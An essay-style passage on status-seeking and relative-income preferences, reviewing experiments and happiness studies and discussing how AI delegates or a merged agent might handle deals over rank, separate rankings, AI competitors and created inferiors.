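Imas and Madarász ran four experiments. In the first, the T-shirt study, random exclusion raised people's offers by nearly half on average and doubled the median offer from $2.50 to $5. The researchers roughly estimate α at 0.9 from this study, but they warn against giving it much weight because participants may have overestimated how much the others wanted a shirt. The experimenters also excluded people publicly, face to face, which may have strengthened the effect.

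In the second experiment, 274 people in groups of four, six or eight could bid for a single T-shirt. The highest bidder won and paid their bid. When the experimenters excluded two people at random from a group of six, the remaining four bid nearly 60% more on average than people in groups where all six could bid. In auctions, people usually bid less when they have fewer rivals.

The experimenters also ran sessions in which they excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least. The remaining bidders knew that the excluded people were less keen, and their bids stayed close to those in the ordinary auction. This suggests that bidders were responding to other people's frustrated wishes and not just to their exclusion. The evidence is fairly thin, however, because this difference was statistically significant when two people were excluded but not when one or three were.

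The third experiment moved online, where nobody could see who was excluded, and used a print of a painting by one of the researchers. Each of 446 participants was matched with three other people and stated the most they would pay for the print if one, two or all three of the others faced a coin toss that could bar them from buying. Participants who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did offered 32 cents more when two people faced a toss than when one did, and 68 cents more when all three did, a rise of almost a fifth on an average offer of $3.67. In a separate test, people who had been given the print valued it 70 cents more than people who had not, so exclusion mattered about as much as ownership. When participants knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did, the number of people facing a toss made no significant difference.

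Responses in this experiment also varied a lot from person to person. Among those who knew that the others were at least as keen, 51% offered more as the risk of exclusion rose, 29% did not change their offer, and 20% offered less. The model predicts no effect when the others are less keen, but 26% still offered more in that case. Some of the 51% may therefore have been responding to something other than the risk of exclusion, or answering inconsistently.

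In the last experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for the print if everyone could buy it, and what they would pay if only 60 people, chosen at random, could buy it. The median offer rose from $4 to $6. Again about half (53%) offered more when others were excluded, while 22% offered less. A seller who paid at least $2 to supply each print would have made more profit by turning away 40% of the customers.

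These are small purchases, and people who want a print that others can't have may not feel the same way about wealth in general. The results still pose a problem for a merged agent that tries to give everyone what they ask for, because if everyone who wanted a print got one, about half of the owners might value theirs less. The effect may also depend on whether a human or an AI made the item. Imas's *What Will Be Scarce?* cites an experiment with Mandel in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44% and that of AI-generated art by 21%.

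### Burning money and avoiding last place

In 2001, Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald tested whether people would pay to make others poorer. Participants won money by betting, and some also received an arbitrary bonus. They could then anonymously "burn" other people's winnings if they gave up some of their own. Most participants did so, even though destroying a dollar cost them up to 25 cents.

The experiment shows that some people will pay to destroy others' wealth, but not that their weights are above 1. If Ana compares herself only with Ben, she should pay 25 cents to destroy one of his dollars whenever her weight is above 0.25. If she compares herself with the average of three people, destroying one person's dollar lowers that average by only a third of a dollar, so she should pay only if her weight is above 0.75. To find people with weights above 1, the experimenters would have had to charge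 much more. Some participants may also have burned money because they thought the bonuses were unfair, or because they expected others to burn theirs.

*Are there Social Limits to Growth?* (Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg, 1998) cites Franz Boas's description of the potlatch among the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest, in which chiefs publicly destroyed their own property to gain rank. A chief would burn blankets or a canoe, or break a valuable copper, and a rival who could not soon destroy as much lost influence. This suggests that the chiefs wanted esteem more than a lead in possessions. It also shows that costly status contests occur outside rich societies.

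Ilyana Kuziemko and co-authors (2014) studied a narrower wish, to avoid being last. They gave the players in a group sums of money a dollar apart and showed everyone the ranking. Each player then chose whether to give $2 to the person just above them or the person just below. If they gave it to the person below, that person overtook them. Players in second-to-last place were the most likely to give the money to the richer person above them. In a different game, players in last place took gambles that could lift them out of it, while players in other places turned down similar gambles.

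The researchers found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Americans who earned just above the minimum wage were the most likely to oppose raising it, perhaps because a higher minimum would let the lowest-paid workers catch up with them. If the wish to avoid last place is common, delegates may have more trouble with the bottom of a ranking than the top, because many people can live without being first, but someone has to be last in any ranking without ties.

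### Income rank and happiness

Studies of happiness ask people how satisfied they are and compare the answers with their incomes. In 2005 Erzo Luttmer matched repeated survey interviews with the same Americans to average earnings in the areas where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours reported being less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income. This would put the relative weight close to 1, well above the average in Costa Rica.

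Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore (2010) used data on British adults to test how well several kinds of income comparison predict life satisfaction. A person's income rank within a comparison group predicted their life satisfaction, while their absolute income and the group's average income added no predictive power. People also gave more weight to comparisons with those who earned more than to comparisons with those who earned less.

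Rank is hard to separate from income within one country because people with higher incomes also have higher ranks. In *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026) dealt with this by comparing more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. An income that puts someone near the top in a poor country may put them near the bottom in a rich one. The correlation between income and national rank averaged 0.97 within countries but was only 0.50 in the pooled sample.

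People rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. When the analysis included both income rank and absolute income, along with controls for personal circumstances and national conditions, moving from the bottom to the top of the national income ranking was associated with a rise of 0.97 points, roughly twice the gap between unemployed people and people employed full-time. Absolute income had no statistically significant effect. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that doubling everyone's income would add only about 0.05 points, half as much as climbing ten places in a ranking of a hundred.

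The researchers also tested whether the size of the gaps mattered, and found no sign that it did in most countries. If people care about order and not about gaps, a deal between delegates that preserves the order takes no status from anyone. But if absolute income adds almost nothing to well-being, sharing the savings from a merger would not make people much happier. The study gave little support to Boyce and co-authors' finding about upward comparisons, which did not show up consistently from year to year.

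Two other results fit the idea that standing matters. Quispe-Torreblanca, Brown and colleagues, in *Inequality and social rank*, found that a 10% rise in income went with a gain in life satisfaction more than twice as large in low-inequality countries as in high-inequality ones. Incomes are closer together in more equal countries, so the same rise moves a person past more people. The University of Leicester's *Economic inequality is not “bad for everyone”, new research shows* (2025) describes a study of wealthy countries in which higher earners benefited from greater inequality. The study's author thinks this is because they can look down on others from further up. If so, the size of the income gaps matters too, since greater inequality can widen them without changing anybody's rank.

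### Evidence that absolute income matters

In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives. Life satisfaction rose about as steeply with average income between countries as it did with personal income within them. If people cared only about their national rank, rich countries would be no happier than poor ones, because every country has the same share of people in its top and bottom tenths. Stevenson and Wolfers concluded that absolute income clearly matters and that comparisons play a more limited role.

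They were responding to Richard Easterlin, who had found that average happiness in a country stayed roughly constant as the country grew richer. Alpizar and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people's standards rise with national income. Someone who says they are "very happy" in a rich society may be happier than someone who gives the same answer in a poor one.

The study of 109 countries can be partly reconciled with Stevenson and Wolfers. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues controlled for differences in national development. When they left out these controls, absolute income became statistically significant, which they explain by saying that it then stands in for things like infrastructure and public services. But these are among the things a richer society buys. If a merger made everyone richer and the merged agent spent part of the savings on better hospitals, people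 could gain in a way that the estimate for personal income leaves out.

The result for rank also depends on how one measures income. When the researchers adjusted incomes for household size, rank no longer had a significant association with well-being. They suggest that people compare the incomes they can see and talk about, not adjusted ones. That is plausible, but a finding that disappears under a reasonable alternative measure deserves some caution. All these studies may also partly measure the effects of security or access to scarce housing, since a higher income rank brings both.

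How much people care about rank seems to depend a good deal on culture. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that the association with rank was over three times larger in the most materialistic countries, and about 80% smaller in the countries with the highest civic engagement. *On relative income and life satisfaction* (2025) reports that relative income matters less, and absolute income more, in rich countries than in poor ones, which is the opposite of what Hirsch expected. The effect of relative income was weaker in countries with more individualism and trust in other people, and stronger in more unequal countries. These are correlations between countries, so they don't show that making people more trusting would lower the weight they put on rank.

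### How many people are above the threshold

The choice experiments suggest that typical weights are well below 1. With a weight of 0.4, a deal that gives everyone an extra pound is worth as much to each person as getting 60p when nobody else gains. Luttmer's estimate is much less encouraging, and the happiness studies disagree too much to rule it out. Those studies also measure how satisfied people feel, which may differ from what people would tell a delegate to pursue.

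With a mean weight of 0.4, a merger of everyone would produce plenty of savings to share. If people compare themselves with the average of the others, some division of the savings benefits everyone as long as the mean weight is below 1. In the Costa Rican sample, the mean would reach 1 only if the 31% with the highest weights averaged about 2.9.

Deals between two people fail more easily. The weights of an average pair have a product of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, far below the level at which a deal becomes impossible. But if the Costa Rican shares held more widely, about one in ten random pairs would consist of two people from the high-weight group. A deal would be worth very little to such a pair if both weights were 0.95, and would be impossible if both were above 1.

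A minority like this also matters in a larger merger because joining is voluntary. Delegates for people with weights above 1 would refuse to join without more than an equal share of the savings, and none of the surveys provides a reliable way to tell these people from those who only pretend to care about rank.

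## Paying people to accept a lower rank

Some people care more about rank than others, and they may be able to pay the others to accept a lower one. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara compete for three places that score 3, 2 and 1. Each step up is worth 5 to Ana, 2 to Ben and 1 to Cara, measured in units of some other good that they all value equally. If they draw lots with even odds, each expects a score of 2, so their places are worth 10, 4 and 2 to them on average, a total of 16. If the places instead go in order of how much each person cares about rank, they are worth 15, 4 and 1, a total of 20.

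Compared with the draw, Ana gains 5, Ben neither gains nor loses, and Cara loses 1. If Ana gives 2 units of the other good to Cara and 1 to Ben, she is still 2 ahead, and all three delegates should prefer this to the draw. The scores add up to 6 in any order, so the gain comes entirely from differences in how much people care about rank. If each step were worth 2 to everyone, every order would be worth 12 and they would have no reason to trade.

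A merged agent that gave the three equal weight would put Ana first anyway. But it would have no reason to compensate Cara, because moving the other good from Ana to Cara doesn't change the total. The delegates therefore have to agree on the payment before they merge. Its size depends on what each would get without a deal. If Cara would otherwise come first and Ana last, Cara would lose 2 by swapping places and Ana would gain 10, so Cara could ask for more.

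### Rank and pay at work

Frank (1984) argued in *Interdependent Preferences and the Competitive Wage Structure* that workers already make trades of this kind. Suppose Ana's work brings in £100 a day and Ben's £80, and they compare themselves mainly with their colleagues. Ana would give up £7 a day to rank above a colleague, and Ben would want an extra £3 a day to rank below one. If their employer pays Ana £95 and Ben £85, each is £2 a day better off than if they earned the full value of their work among colleagues of equal rank. The employer still pays £180 in total, the same amount their work brings in.

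If this is right, pay within a firm varies less than its workers' output does. Frank also concluded that workers are better off this way than if each were paid the full value of their own work. Friedman, in *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution*, notes that the market outcome somewhat resembles income redistribution. Frank has used the argument to defend government redistribution.

Frank expected the effect to be stronger where colleagues spend more time together. His own comparison of occupations, also published in 1984, was consistent with this. Pay followed sales more closely among estate agents, who work largely apart, than among car salespeople, who share a showroom.

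Later tests gave mixed results. *Are CEO's paid their marginal product?* (Klinedinst, 1991) covers 143 chief executives of large American companies in 1988 and 1989. In the 25 cases with the highest return on shareholders' money, the return averaged 38% and the executive got about $1.28 million in salary and bonus. In the 25 lowest, the return averaged −7.5% and the executive got about $1 million. This small gap is weak evidence of compressed pay because returns also depend on luck and industry and, more importantly, because all these executives were at the top of their own firms, so the gap doesn't measure trades between high and low ranks. Comparisons with other staff suggest that pay was not compressed. Chief executives earned about 19 times as much as an engineer in 1960 and over 44 times as much in 1988, which Klinedinst thinks may reflect their power over their own pay.

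*Big fish in small pond or small fish in big pond?* (Cardoso, 2007) used over 9 million observations of Portuguese workers. After allowing for differences in productivity, it found that workers who stood 10 percentage points higher in their firm's wage ranking earned 5% to 6% more, whereas Frank's theory predicts that they would earn less. But a raise automatically moves a worker up a ranking based on wages, so this test was unlikely to find a trade-off between pay and rank even if one exists.

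Cardoso's results for occupational prestige fit Frank's theory better. Prestigious jobs generally paid more, but the premium was smaller in firms whose jobs varied widely in prestige. An extra 10 points on a 100-point prestige scale went with a little over 2% more pay in those firms, compared with about 3% in more uniform ones. People may accept less money for a prestigious job when some of their colleagues have much less prestigious ones.

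Workers can ask for compensation for a lower rank because they can leave. *The Pond Dilemma with Heterogeneous Relative Concerns* (Gola, 2024) models two-person teams whose members care about their own wage and, to varying degrees, about the gap between their wages. In this model, some productive teams never form. Suppose Ana would earn 10 and Ben 4 if each worked with an equal, and together they would produce 15. Ana cares only about her own wage, while Ben cares about the gap as much as about his wage. If he gets 5 and she gets 10, the gap cancels out his wage. He needs about 6.33 to be as well off as he would be with an equal, which would leave her with less than 10, so they don't form a team. However, when skilled workers are most productive alongside each other, Gola finds that differences in how much workers care about the gap make all of them better off, since anyone can still choose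 an equal as a partner.

In a merger of a whole society, Cara can't escape comparison with Ana by refusing to join, so her delegate can demand payment only for giving up the rank she would otherwise have had. If she would have come last anyway, her delegate can't demand payment for accepting last place.

### Lotteries for rank and wealth together

People who care equally about rank can still gain from a deal if a high rank makes other goods more valuable. Becker and colleagues assume that it does, partly because people of high status have access to clubs, friends and other costly pleasures that are closed to people of low status.

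For example, suppose Ana and Ben have 100 units of consumption to share, and each person's utility is their status times the square root of their consumption. Status is 2 for whoever comes first and 1 for the other. If they give 20 units to whoever comes first and 80 to the other, the two ranks are equally good, and each person has a utility of about 8.9. But both have a higher expected utility if they toss a coin for first place and give the winner the 80 units as well. The winner then has a utility of about 17.9 and the loser about 4.5, so each person's expected utility before the toss is about 11.2.

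The loser gets no compensation except for having had a fair chance of winning. This is the best deal only because higher status makes consumption more valuable. If status had no effect on the value of consumption, the best lottery would give the winner and the loser equal consumption, and if it lowered that value, the winner would get less than the loser.

Becker and colleagues extend this to a whole population and show that people with equal incomes would choose to gamble until their incomes were unequal. If Ana starts somewhat richer than Ben, they gamble for the same two prizes, but she has better odds. If she is already rich enough to have the winner's prize without gambling, neither of them wants a lottery. There is little evidence, though, that people take more risks when wealth is more equal.

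When people can buy status, the result is what a planner maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would choose. A merged agent with equal weights would therefore choose the 80–20 split, but it would be indifferent to who got the 80, so the delegates would have to draw lots first. If status depends on income rank instead, gamblers who win push others down the ranking, and those who lose let others move up. Private gambling can then produce more or less inequality than the planner would choose, while a merged agent could take these effects into account.

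How people buy status also affects how much they waste. In the model, people can rank themselves by how much they own of a useless good. This wastes nothing if the supply is fixed, but if people can make more of the good, they waste resources doing so, since a small stock is enough to rank everyone. Delegates could avoid this by using a fixed number of tokens.

### Prices for ranks

If Ana pays Cara for taking last place, Cara's delegate has a reason to exaggerate how much Cara minds. Ana gains 5, so the delegate could demand 4 and Ana would still benefit, even though Cara loses only 1.

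The delegates can limit such claims by using them to decide the order as well as the payments. Suppose anyone who ends up below the place they expected from the draw receives what they claim to have lost, and those who end up above theirs pay for it. Say Ana and Ben tell the truth, and each step is worth 1 to Cara. If she claims 1.9 per step, she comes last and profits by 0.9. If she claims 4, she overtakes Ben for second place and receives nothing. If she claims 6, she comes first and has to pay Ben 2 for a step worth 1 to her. She can still profit by exaggerating, but only if her claim stays below Ben's.

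Xiao studies prices for ranks in a very large group, where each person privately knows how much rank is worth to them. As in Hopkins and Kornienko's measure with γ at ½, a tie counts as halfway between winning and losing. Status therefore runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and is ½ for everyone if they all share one rank. The value of having that status is

θ × status − price,

where θ is how much the person would gain by going from the bottom to the top. Some goods also have a value of their own, which Xiao adds separately.

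Xiao finds that the scheme with the highest total benefit for buyers gives everyone a separate rank, charges more for higher ranks, and shares the proceeds equally. Suppose θ ranges evenly from 0 to 12. Someone with a given θ pays θ²/24, and everyone gets 2 back:

| θ | Benefit if everyone shares one rank | Value of own rank | Price | Share of proceeds | Benefit under the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
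| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Everyone is better off than if they all shared one rank, and Xiao's formulas imply the same for any other smooth spread of θ. Nobody gains by lying. If someone with a θ of 6 claimed 12, they would get a rank worth 6 to them, pay 6 and be left with only their share of the proceeds. Exaggerating doesn't raise that share, because the proceeds are split equally and one person's claim has almost no effect on the total in a large group.

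But the scheme doesn't guarantee people as much as they would get without a merger. If someone with a θ of 6 would otherwise come first, that rank is worth 6 to them. Their delegate should refuse an offer of 3.5 unless other savings from the merger make up the difference.

The benefits also depend on returning the money. If an outside seller kept it, the person with a θ of 6 would be left with 1.5, half as much as from sharing one rank, and even the person with a θ of 12 would only break even. When buyers get nothing back, their best scheme depends on how many people care far more about rank than the rest. The test is the failure rate,

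f(θ)/(1 − F(θ)),

where f is the density of people at θ and 1 − F is the share of people above it. If this rises with θ, extreme attachment to rank is rare, and it is best to give everyone the same rank for free. If it falls, a few people care so much that their gains from separate ranks outweigh the others' losses.

Xiao applies this to education, where students compete through effort that nobody can give back to them. School lotteries or coarser grades can be better for students on average if few students are exceptional. If some have far more ability than the rest, strict ranking can be better on average, although weaker students still lose from it.

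The best scheme also depends on how people feel about ties. If a tie feels as good as a win, sharing one rank is always best for buyers, because everyone can then feel at the top. If a tie feels as bad as a loss, separate ranks are always best.

A seller who offers just one level can get at least half the maximum revenue, and about 92% of it when θ is spread evenly. So if a merged agent had to raise money by selling ranks to outsiders, it could use a simple scheme without losing much revenue.

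### Paying for a lead in wealth

Suppose Ana has £105 and Ben has £100, and she offers to pay him to stop trying to overtake her. Each pound she gives him reduces her lead by £2. If she pays £2, her lead shrinks from £5 to £1, and if she pays £3, Ben becomes richer than her.

Gola's model has the same problem, since its workers pay each other in wages and also compare wages. If Ana values a pound of her lead as much as a pound of her own, giving Ben £1 costs her the equivalent of £3, because she loses the £1 and her lead shrinks by £2. If Ben doesn't care about the gap, he gains only £1. Money is therefore an inefficient way for Ana to pay him, though in Gola's model teams like theirs can still form when they produce enough extra output.

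Ana would do better to compensate Ben with something that doesn't count towards the ranking, like a longer holiday or the use of a house by the sea. If he can sell it, however, it may count as wealth after all. And if Ana wants to have the better life overall, anything that makes Ben better off reduces her lead.

### When there is little left to pay with

Suppose first place is worth 10 units of satisfaction to Ben, and he would have a 50% chance of getting it without a deal. He would need at least 5 units from other things to give up that chance. If he already has nearly everything else he wants, and nothing else could give him more than 2 further units, Ana can't pay him enough, however rich she is and however much first place is worth to her.

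She could still buy part of his chance of first place. For 2 units he would give up 20 percentage points, leaving him with a 30% chance and her with 70%. For him to gain anything, she would probably have to offer slightly less or ask for a smaller part of his chance.

How often this happens depends on whether people's other wants can be fully satisfied. In Becker and colleagues' model, the problem is milder. The price of status rises as an economy grows, because there are more goods to consume but no more high positions. People can still pay for rank, but they have to give up more of other things.

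If the delegates have little else to offer, they can trade turns in first place, with Ana going first and Ben later. This helps if Ana and Ben value first place most at different times. Suppose it is worth 8 to Ana in this decade and 2 in the next, while it is worth 4 and then 6 to Ben. If they toss a coin for it at the start of each decade, each expects 5 in total. If Ana has it first and Ben second, she gets 8 and he gets 6.

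Without such differences, taking turns spreads the rank more evenly but doesn't create extra value. If Ana, Ben and Cara rotate through the three places in the first example, their average total is 16, the same as with an even draw. Taking turns may be worse than a draw if people mind losing first place more than never having had it.

The agreement also has to be binding, because Ana will have a reason to break it once she has had her turn. A merged agent that controls the wealth of both can make Ben the richer one in the second decade, but it can't give each of them a turn at being the first person to climb a mountain.

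### When payment spoils the rank

Ana may pay Ben to step aside and still not get the esteem she wanted from first place, because it depends on other people's opinion of her, which Ben can't sell. *Social status and economic performance* stresses that status rests on the collective judgement of a group. It also discusses the sociologist Max Weber's view that letting money alone buy the same honour as birth or way of life would threaten the whole status order.

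Harsanyi suggested that status provides a sense of security within a group and a better chance of associating with other groups. If Cara loses these by coming last, the extra consumption that Ana's payment allows may not make up for the loss.

Esteem and payment are sometimes compatible. Becker and colleagues point out that people have openly traded some status positions throughout history. But where people admire a rank only if it was earned, paying for it can make it worth much less. Suppose first place is worth 10 to Ana with other people's admiration and 3 without it, and Ben wants 4 to step aside. If paying him would lose her that admiration, her delegate should turn down the deal, because she would be paying 4 for something worth 3.

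## Giving people separate rankings to lead

The delegates don't have to ask Ben to give up first place if he and Ana can each lead a different ranking. People differ in their talents, what they think is worth doing and who they know, so there might be enough rankings for everyone to lead one.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have these scores out of 10 in three skills:

| | Chess | Singing | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
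| Ana | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Cara | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Ana, Ben and Cara each judge all three people by a weighted average of their skills, with a weight of 0.6 on the judge's own best skill and 0.2 on each of the other two. By Ana's weights, Ana scores 7.2, Cara 6 and Ben 4.8. Ben comes first by his own weights, with 7.2, and Cara comes first by hers. But if all three put the 0.6 weight on chess, they agree that Ana is first and Ben is last.

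In the earlier formula for joint utility, the scores for rank add up to a fixed total. That no longer holds if each person wants only to come first in a ranking that uses their own weights. All three can then have the top score at once, so the merged agent doesn't have to choose between them.

The example works because everyone is best at something. Suppose there are only two skills, chess and singing. Ana scores 9 and 2, Ben scores 2 and 9, and Cara scores 5 and 5. Cara is second at both skills, but no weighting puts her first, because either Ana or Ben always has a weighted average of at least 5.5.

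A large group needs many skills if most of its members are each to be the best at one. If talents were independent, a member of a group of 150 people with 150 skills would have a 63% chance of being the best at something. Raising that to 95% would take about 450 skills, and more if people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

### Nozick on self-esteem

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) argued that people judge how well they do something by comparing themselves with others. In one of his examples, a man in an isolated mountain village sinks 15 of 150 jump shots with a basketball. Because everyone else there sinks only one, he thinks he is very good until the basketball star Jerry West comes along.

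If this is right, nobody gains self-esteem from something everyone has, such as an opposable thumb or, in a literate society, the ability to read. Leon Trotsky predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. Nozick replied that average people at that level would not think they were very good at anything those three did. Even if a merged agent spent its savings on teaching everyone to play superb chess, the players would still want to know who was best.

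In Nozick's model, each person values several dimensions, such as wealth or physical grace, and gives each one a weight. People rate their own scores partly by comparison with a reference group, and they combine the ratings in different ways. Some add them up, others are content if they do well on one important dimension, and others feel worthless if they do badly on any.

Extra rankings help people who dwell on their successes and hurt people who dwell on their failures. If a large population is ranked on five independent skills, the average person's best skill puts them ahead of about 83% of the population, and their worst puts them ahead of only about 17%. *Envy*, a chapter that discusses Nozick's argument, presumes that people resent being poorly endowed in any one respect as bitterly as having less money.

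Nozick doubted that equalising wealth would reduce envy much, because people would compare their looks, intelligence or athletic ability instead. With fewer differences left to compare, more people might find that they did well at nothing. He thought a society should instead have no shared ranking of which qualities matter most, so that each person had a better chance of doing well at something that some others also value.

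In *Evasive Erudition*, the economist Robin Hanson asks why it is better to be in the top 4% of one of five rankings than in the top 20% of a single one. Five rankings have room for at most 20% of people in their top 4%, so the achievement is no rarer. The five-skill example suggests that the benefit comes from letting people judge themselves by their best skill. The average person is then ahead of 83% of the others, but is in the middle under any common weighting of the skills.

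Hanson suspects, however, that people keep an overall ranking in mind and welcome success in a special field because it raises their place in the overall ranking. Someone who thinks this way can gain only if someone else falls in that ranking.

The philosopher Andrew Mason denied that self-esteem has to be comparative. As *The Problem of Self-Esteem* (2019) explains, he argued that a boat-builder can see whether a boat floats without looking at anyone else's, and a golfer can take pride in playing as well as they are able to. Nozick had anticipated the golfer example and thought that praising someone for fulfilling more of their potential than most people do just introduces another comparison. Mason answered that comparing performances can't show whether people did their best, since one person may have started with more talent.

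Mason seems to be right about many people, and Nozick himself allowed that someone can want to be as wise as possible without wanting to be wiser than others. But a person who is satisfied when the boat floats doesn't have a status goal, so persuading Ana to care about boats in this way would replace her status goal rather than satisfy it.

Mason also objected that people don't have equal access to the activities that suit them. Many take unsuitable jobs because they need the money, and some skills have no market value. *The Problem of Self-Esteem* argues that people might find a niche more easily in an economy where they no longer had to work. A merged agent could spend some of its savings on lessons, workshops and free time.

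The merged agent might also do harm by organising the rankings. Nozick warned that a central effort to abolish a common standard can create a new one, because the more widely people support the effort, the more they judge each other by their contributions to it. Similarly, if the merged agent awarded medals in ten thousand skills, people could rank each other by how many medals they had won.

### Smaller groups

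Dividing people into groups, like adding skills, creates more first places. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) observed that people mostly compare themselves with others in the same or similar groups. He expected a just society to contain many associations, which would divide it into "noncomparing groups" and make differences in wealth less painful. He also expected the better-off not to flaunt what they had.

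Dividing people into groups creates more last places as well as more first ones. Suppose four people have fortunes of 40, 30, 20 and 10. If the two richest form one group and the two poorest form another, the person with 20 rises from third place to first, but the person with 30 falls from second place to last. People who mainly want to avoid last place, like many players in Kuziemko's experiments, could be worse off on balance.

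Dividing the group reduces the gaps. In a single group with an average of 25, the four people are 15 ahead, 5 ahead, 5 behind and 15 behind. In two groups, each person is only 5 ahead of or behind their group's average. If being behind hurts twice as much as being ahead pleases, the total effect on their well-being improves from −20 to −10. Smaller groups can therefore help people who hate being far behind, who were the people Rawls was worried about, but they do less for people who want to lead.

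People can also choose their group. Frank's 1985 book *Choosing the Right Pond* argues, in Ethan Zell's summary, that most of us would rather be a big fish in a small pond than a smaller fish in a large one, despite the large pond's clear advantages. Not everyone can make that choice, because a high rank requires others to rank lower, and workers may have to accept lower pay for a high local rank. *Keeping Up with "The Joneses"* presents a model in which comparisons with co-workers prevent complete sorting in the labour market. If skilled people are most productive together, society loses some output when they spread out to avoid each other.

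Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dunbar's Function*, argued that human minds are not suited to a world as large as the modern one. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had estimated a natural human group size of about 150 from the brain and group sizes of other primates, and hunter-gatherer bands typically have 30 to 50 members. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to find something important to be the best at in a band that small. People today rarely meet Bill Gates, but they see so many media stories about the very rich and the very attractive that such people seem common. *Keeping Up With Everybody* (2026) makes a similar complaint about social media, where someone with a comfortable life can feel inadequate because they can always see someone better-looking or better-travelled.

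Yudkowsky thinks inventing new skills is not much of a solution. Being the best at Go means something if many people play Go, but being the best at playing tennis with a football seems artificial. A specialisation is natural if it would arise even without many people trying to stand out. Yudkowsky guessed that the modern world has far more than 50 natural specialisations but far fewer than six billion, roughly its population at the time. If so, most people can't be the world's best at anything natural, though they may be the best in their own community.

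Commenters on *Dunbar's Function* offer some evidence on both sides. One notes that many people move to richer countries even though this can leave them poorer than their new neighbours. Another replies that some immigrants to Canada were despondent for a while because their social position had fallen, even though their income had risen.

A third comment says that academics specialise heavily to find a field small enough to stand out in, but that the most successful ones are extremely competitive and hardly notice anyone except other high achievers. Competition can therefore be intense even within a small reference group.

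### Weight classes and AI opponents

Advanced AI could make it even harder for people to lead a ranking, because AIs may surpass them at every skill worth ranking. One suggested remedy is to have something like the weight classes in martial arts, with each contest limiting the computing power a competitor can use. Unaided people would compete with each other, enhanced people with AIs of similar ability, and the largest minds among themselves. Players might welcome this even if they lose because, as Rawls noted, they share the aim of having a good game, which requires fairly even sides.

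The limits would be hard to enforce. A large mind could work out a strategy and pass it to a small one in compressed form, much as chess players memorise openings that others found through a far larger search. The more serious objection is that the classes are ranked too. Anyone who enters the lightest class has to accept that they would lose in the heavier ones, which suits a boxer only if they want to be the best lightweight rather than the best boxer overall.

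Distance might keep groups separate even without rules. To a mind that ran a billion times faster than a human one, light would seem to travel about a foot per second, and a message to the other side of the Earth would seem to take about two years. Such minds would probably live in small communities with their own hierarchies. But they would still hear about famous strangers eventually, as people did when letters travelled by ship.

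AIs might also join people's status games. *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* predicts that they will become people's friends, romantic partners and competitors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at every kind of mental task.) A commenter on the post points out that technology already lets people feel like winners without beating another person. They can play video games against computer opponents, support a winning team, follow a celebrity online, or join a niche hobby and ignore the others.

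Computer opponents don't solve the problem of scarce first places, even though they don't mind losing. An AI that tries to win will beat Ana. Another commenter compares the contest to toddlers playing basketball against a team of professional stars. If the AI loses on purpose, Ana learns nothing about how well she plays. If it plays at a fixed, published strength, beating it is a real achievement, but Ben could beat it too, and Ana still wouldn't know which of them was better.

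One commenter argues that people usually fixate on status because they feel insecure, and that those who felt safe and loved by their AI friends would care less about it. Such friendships may well help Ana if she wants rank only to be accepted. Another commenter predicts that many people will always find a way to feel insecure without radically better psychological techniques.

### Created inferiors

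In the post "Rubber Souls", Bjartus Tomas proposed creating beings to fill the bottom of the hierarchy. These "underpeople" would have no moral worth, perhaps because they would not be conscious, so nobody would suffer from having a low rank.

A defender of the idea gave two reasons to think people would accept artificial beings as inferiors. People compare themselves with their own social circle more than with the whole world, and they readily treat animals, objects and chatbots as persons. Someone at the bottom of human society could join a circle of artificial beings who looked up to them, and might come to enjoy it even if it seemed repellent at first.

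As Nozick's remark about thumbs suggests, this might fail because having underlings distinguishes nobody if everyone can have them. Ana and Ben could each rule over a thousand underlings and still want to know which of them was richer. A critic of the proposal made the related point that the machines on farms and in factories are already underlings without moral worth. The scheme could work only for people who had stopped comparing themselves with other humans, or who could no longer tell which of their companions were human.

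The more convincing the underpeople are, the harder it is to be sure they have no experiences. If they do, and they dislike their rank, the scheme only moves the suffering to new victims. The delegates might overlook this, because the underpeople would have no delegate and would count only as much as the principals cared about them.

Even a modest chance that created inferiors can suffer could outweigh the benefit of creating them. Suppose Ana gains 5 from having one, and it loses 20 if it can suffer from its position. Creating it does more harm than good, on average, if the chance that it can suffer is above 25%. If Ana needs ten of them to get the same benefit, the threshold for each falls to 2.5%.

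A commenter on a related idea imagined a company that rolls a four-sided die and supplies real slaves on a one, and otherwise paid actors whom no customer can tell from slaves. A customer could take little comfort in hoping for actors.

Designers might try to avoid the problem by making conscious beings that enjoy a low rank. This would satisfy everyone's wishes, including the underlings', but it may still be wrong. One commenter on the post about AGI asks whether creating a conscious being whose main motivation is to date a particular person is a form of slavery. People don't choose their basic desires either, but nobody designed those desires to make them useful to a master. An underling's contentment would not be good evidence that the arrangement was fair, because its makers would have built in that contentment for their own benefit.

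### Rivals and common measures

Separate rankings don't help a person who wants to outrank a particular rival. If Ana wants to play chess better than Ben, becoming the best singer in her choir will not satisfy her. Rawls distinguished general envy, which people feel about the kinds of advantages that better-off people have, from particular envy, which they feel when a rival wins the very thing they wanted, such as an office or someone's love. He thought particular envy was to some extent a permanent part of human life.

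Two rivals can both succeed if they measure success differently. For example, Ana can beat Ben at chess while he beats her at singing. But if each wants to be the richer of the two, adding another ranking cannot satisfy both.

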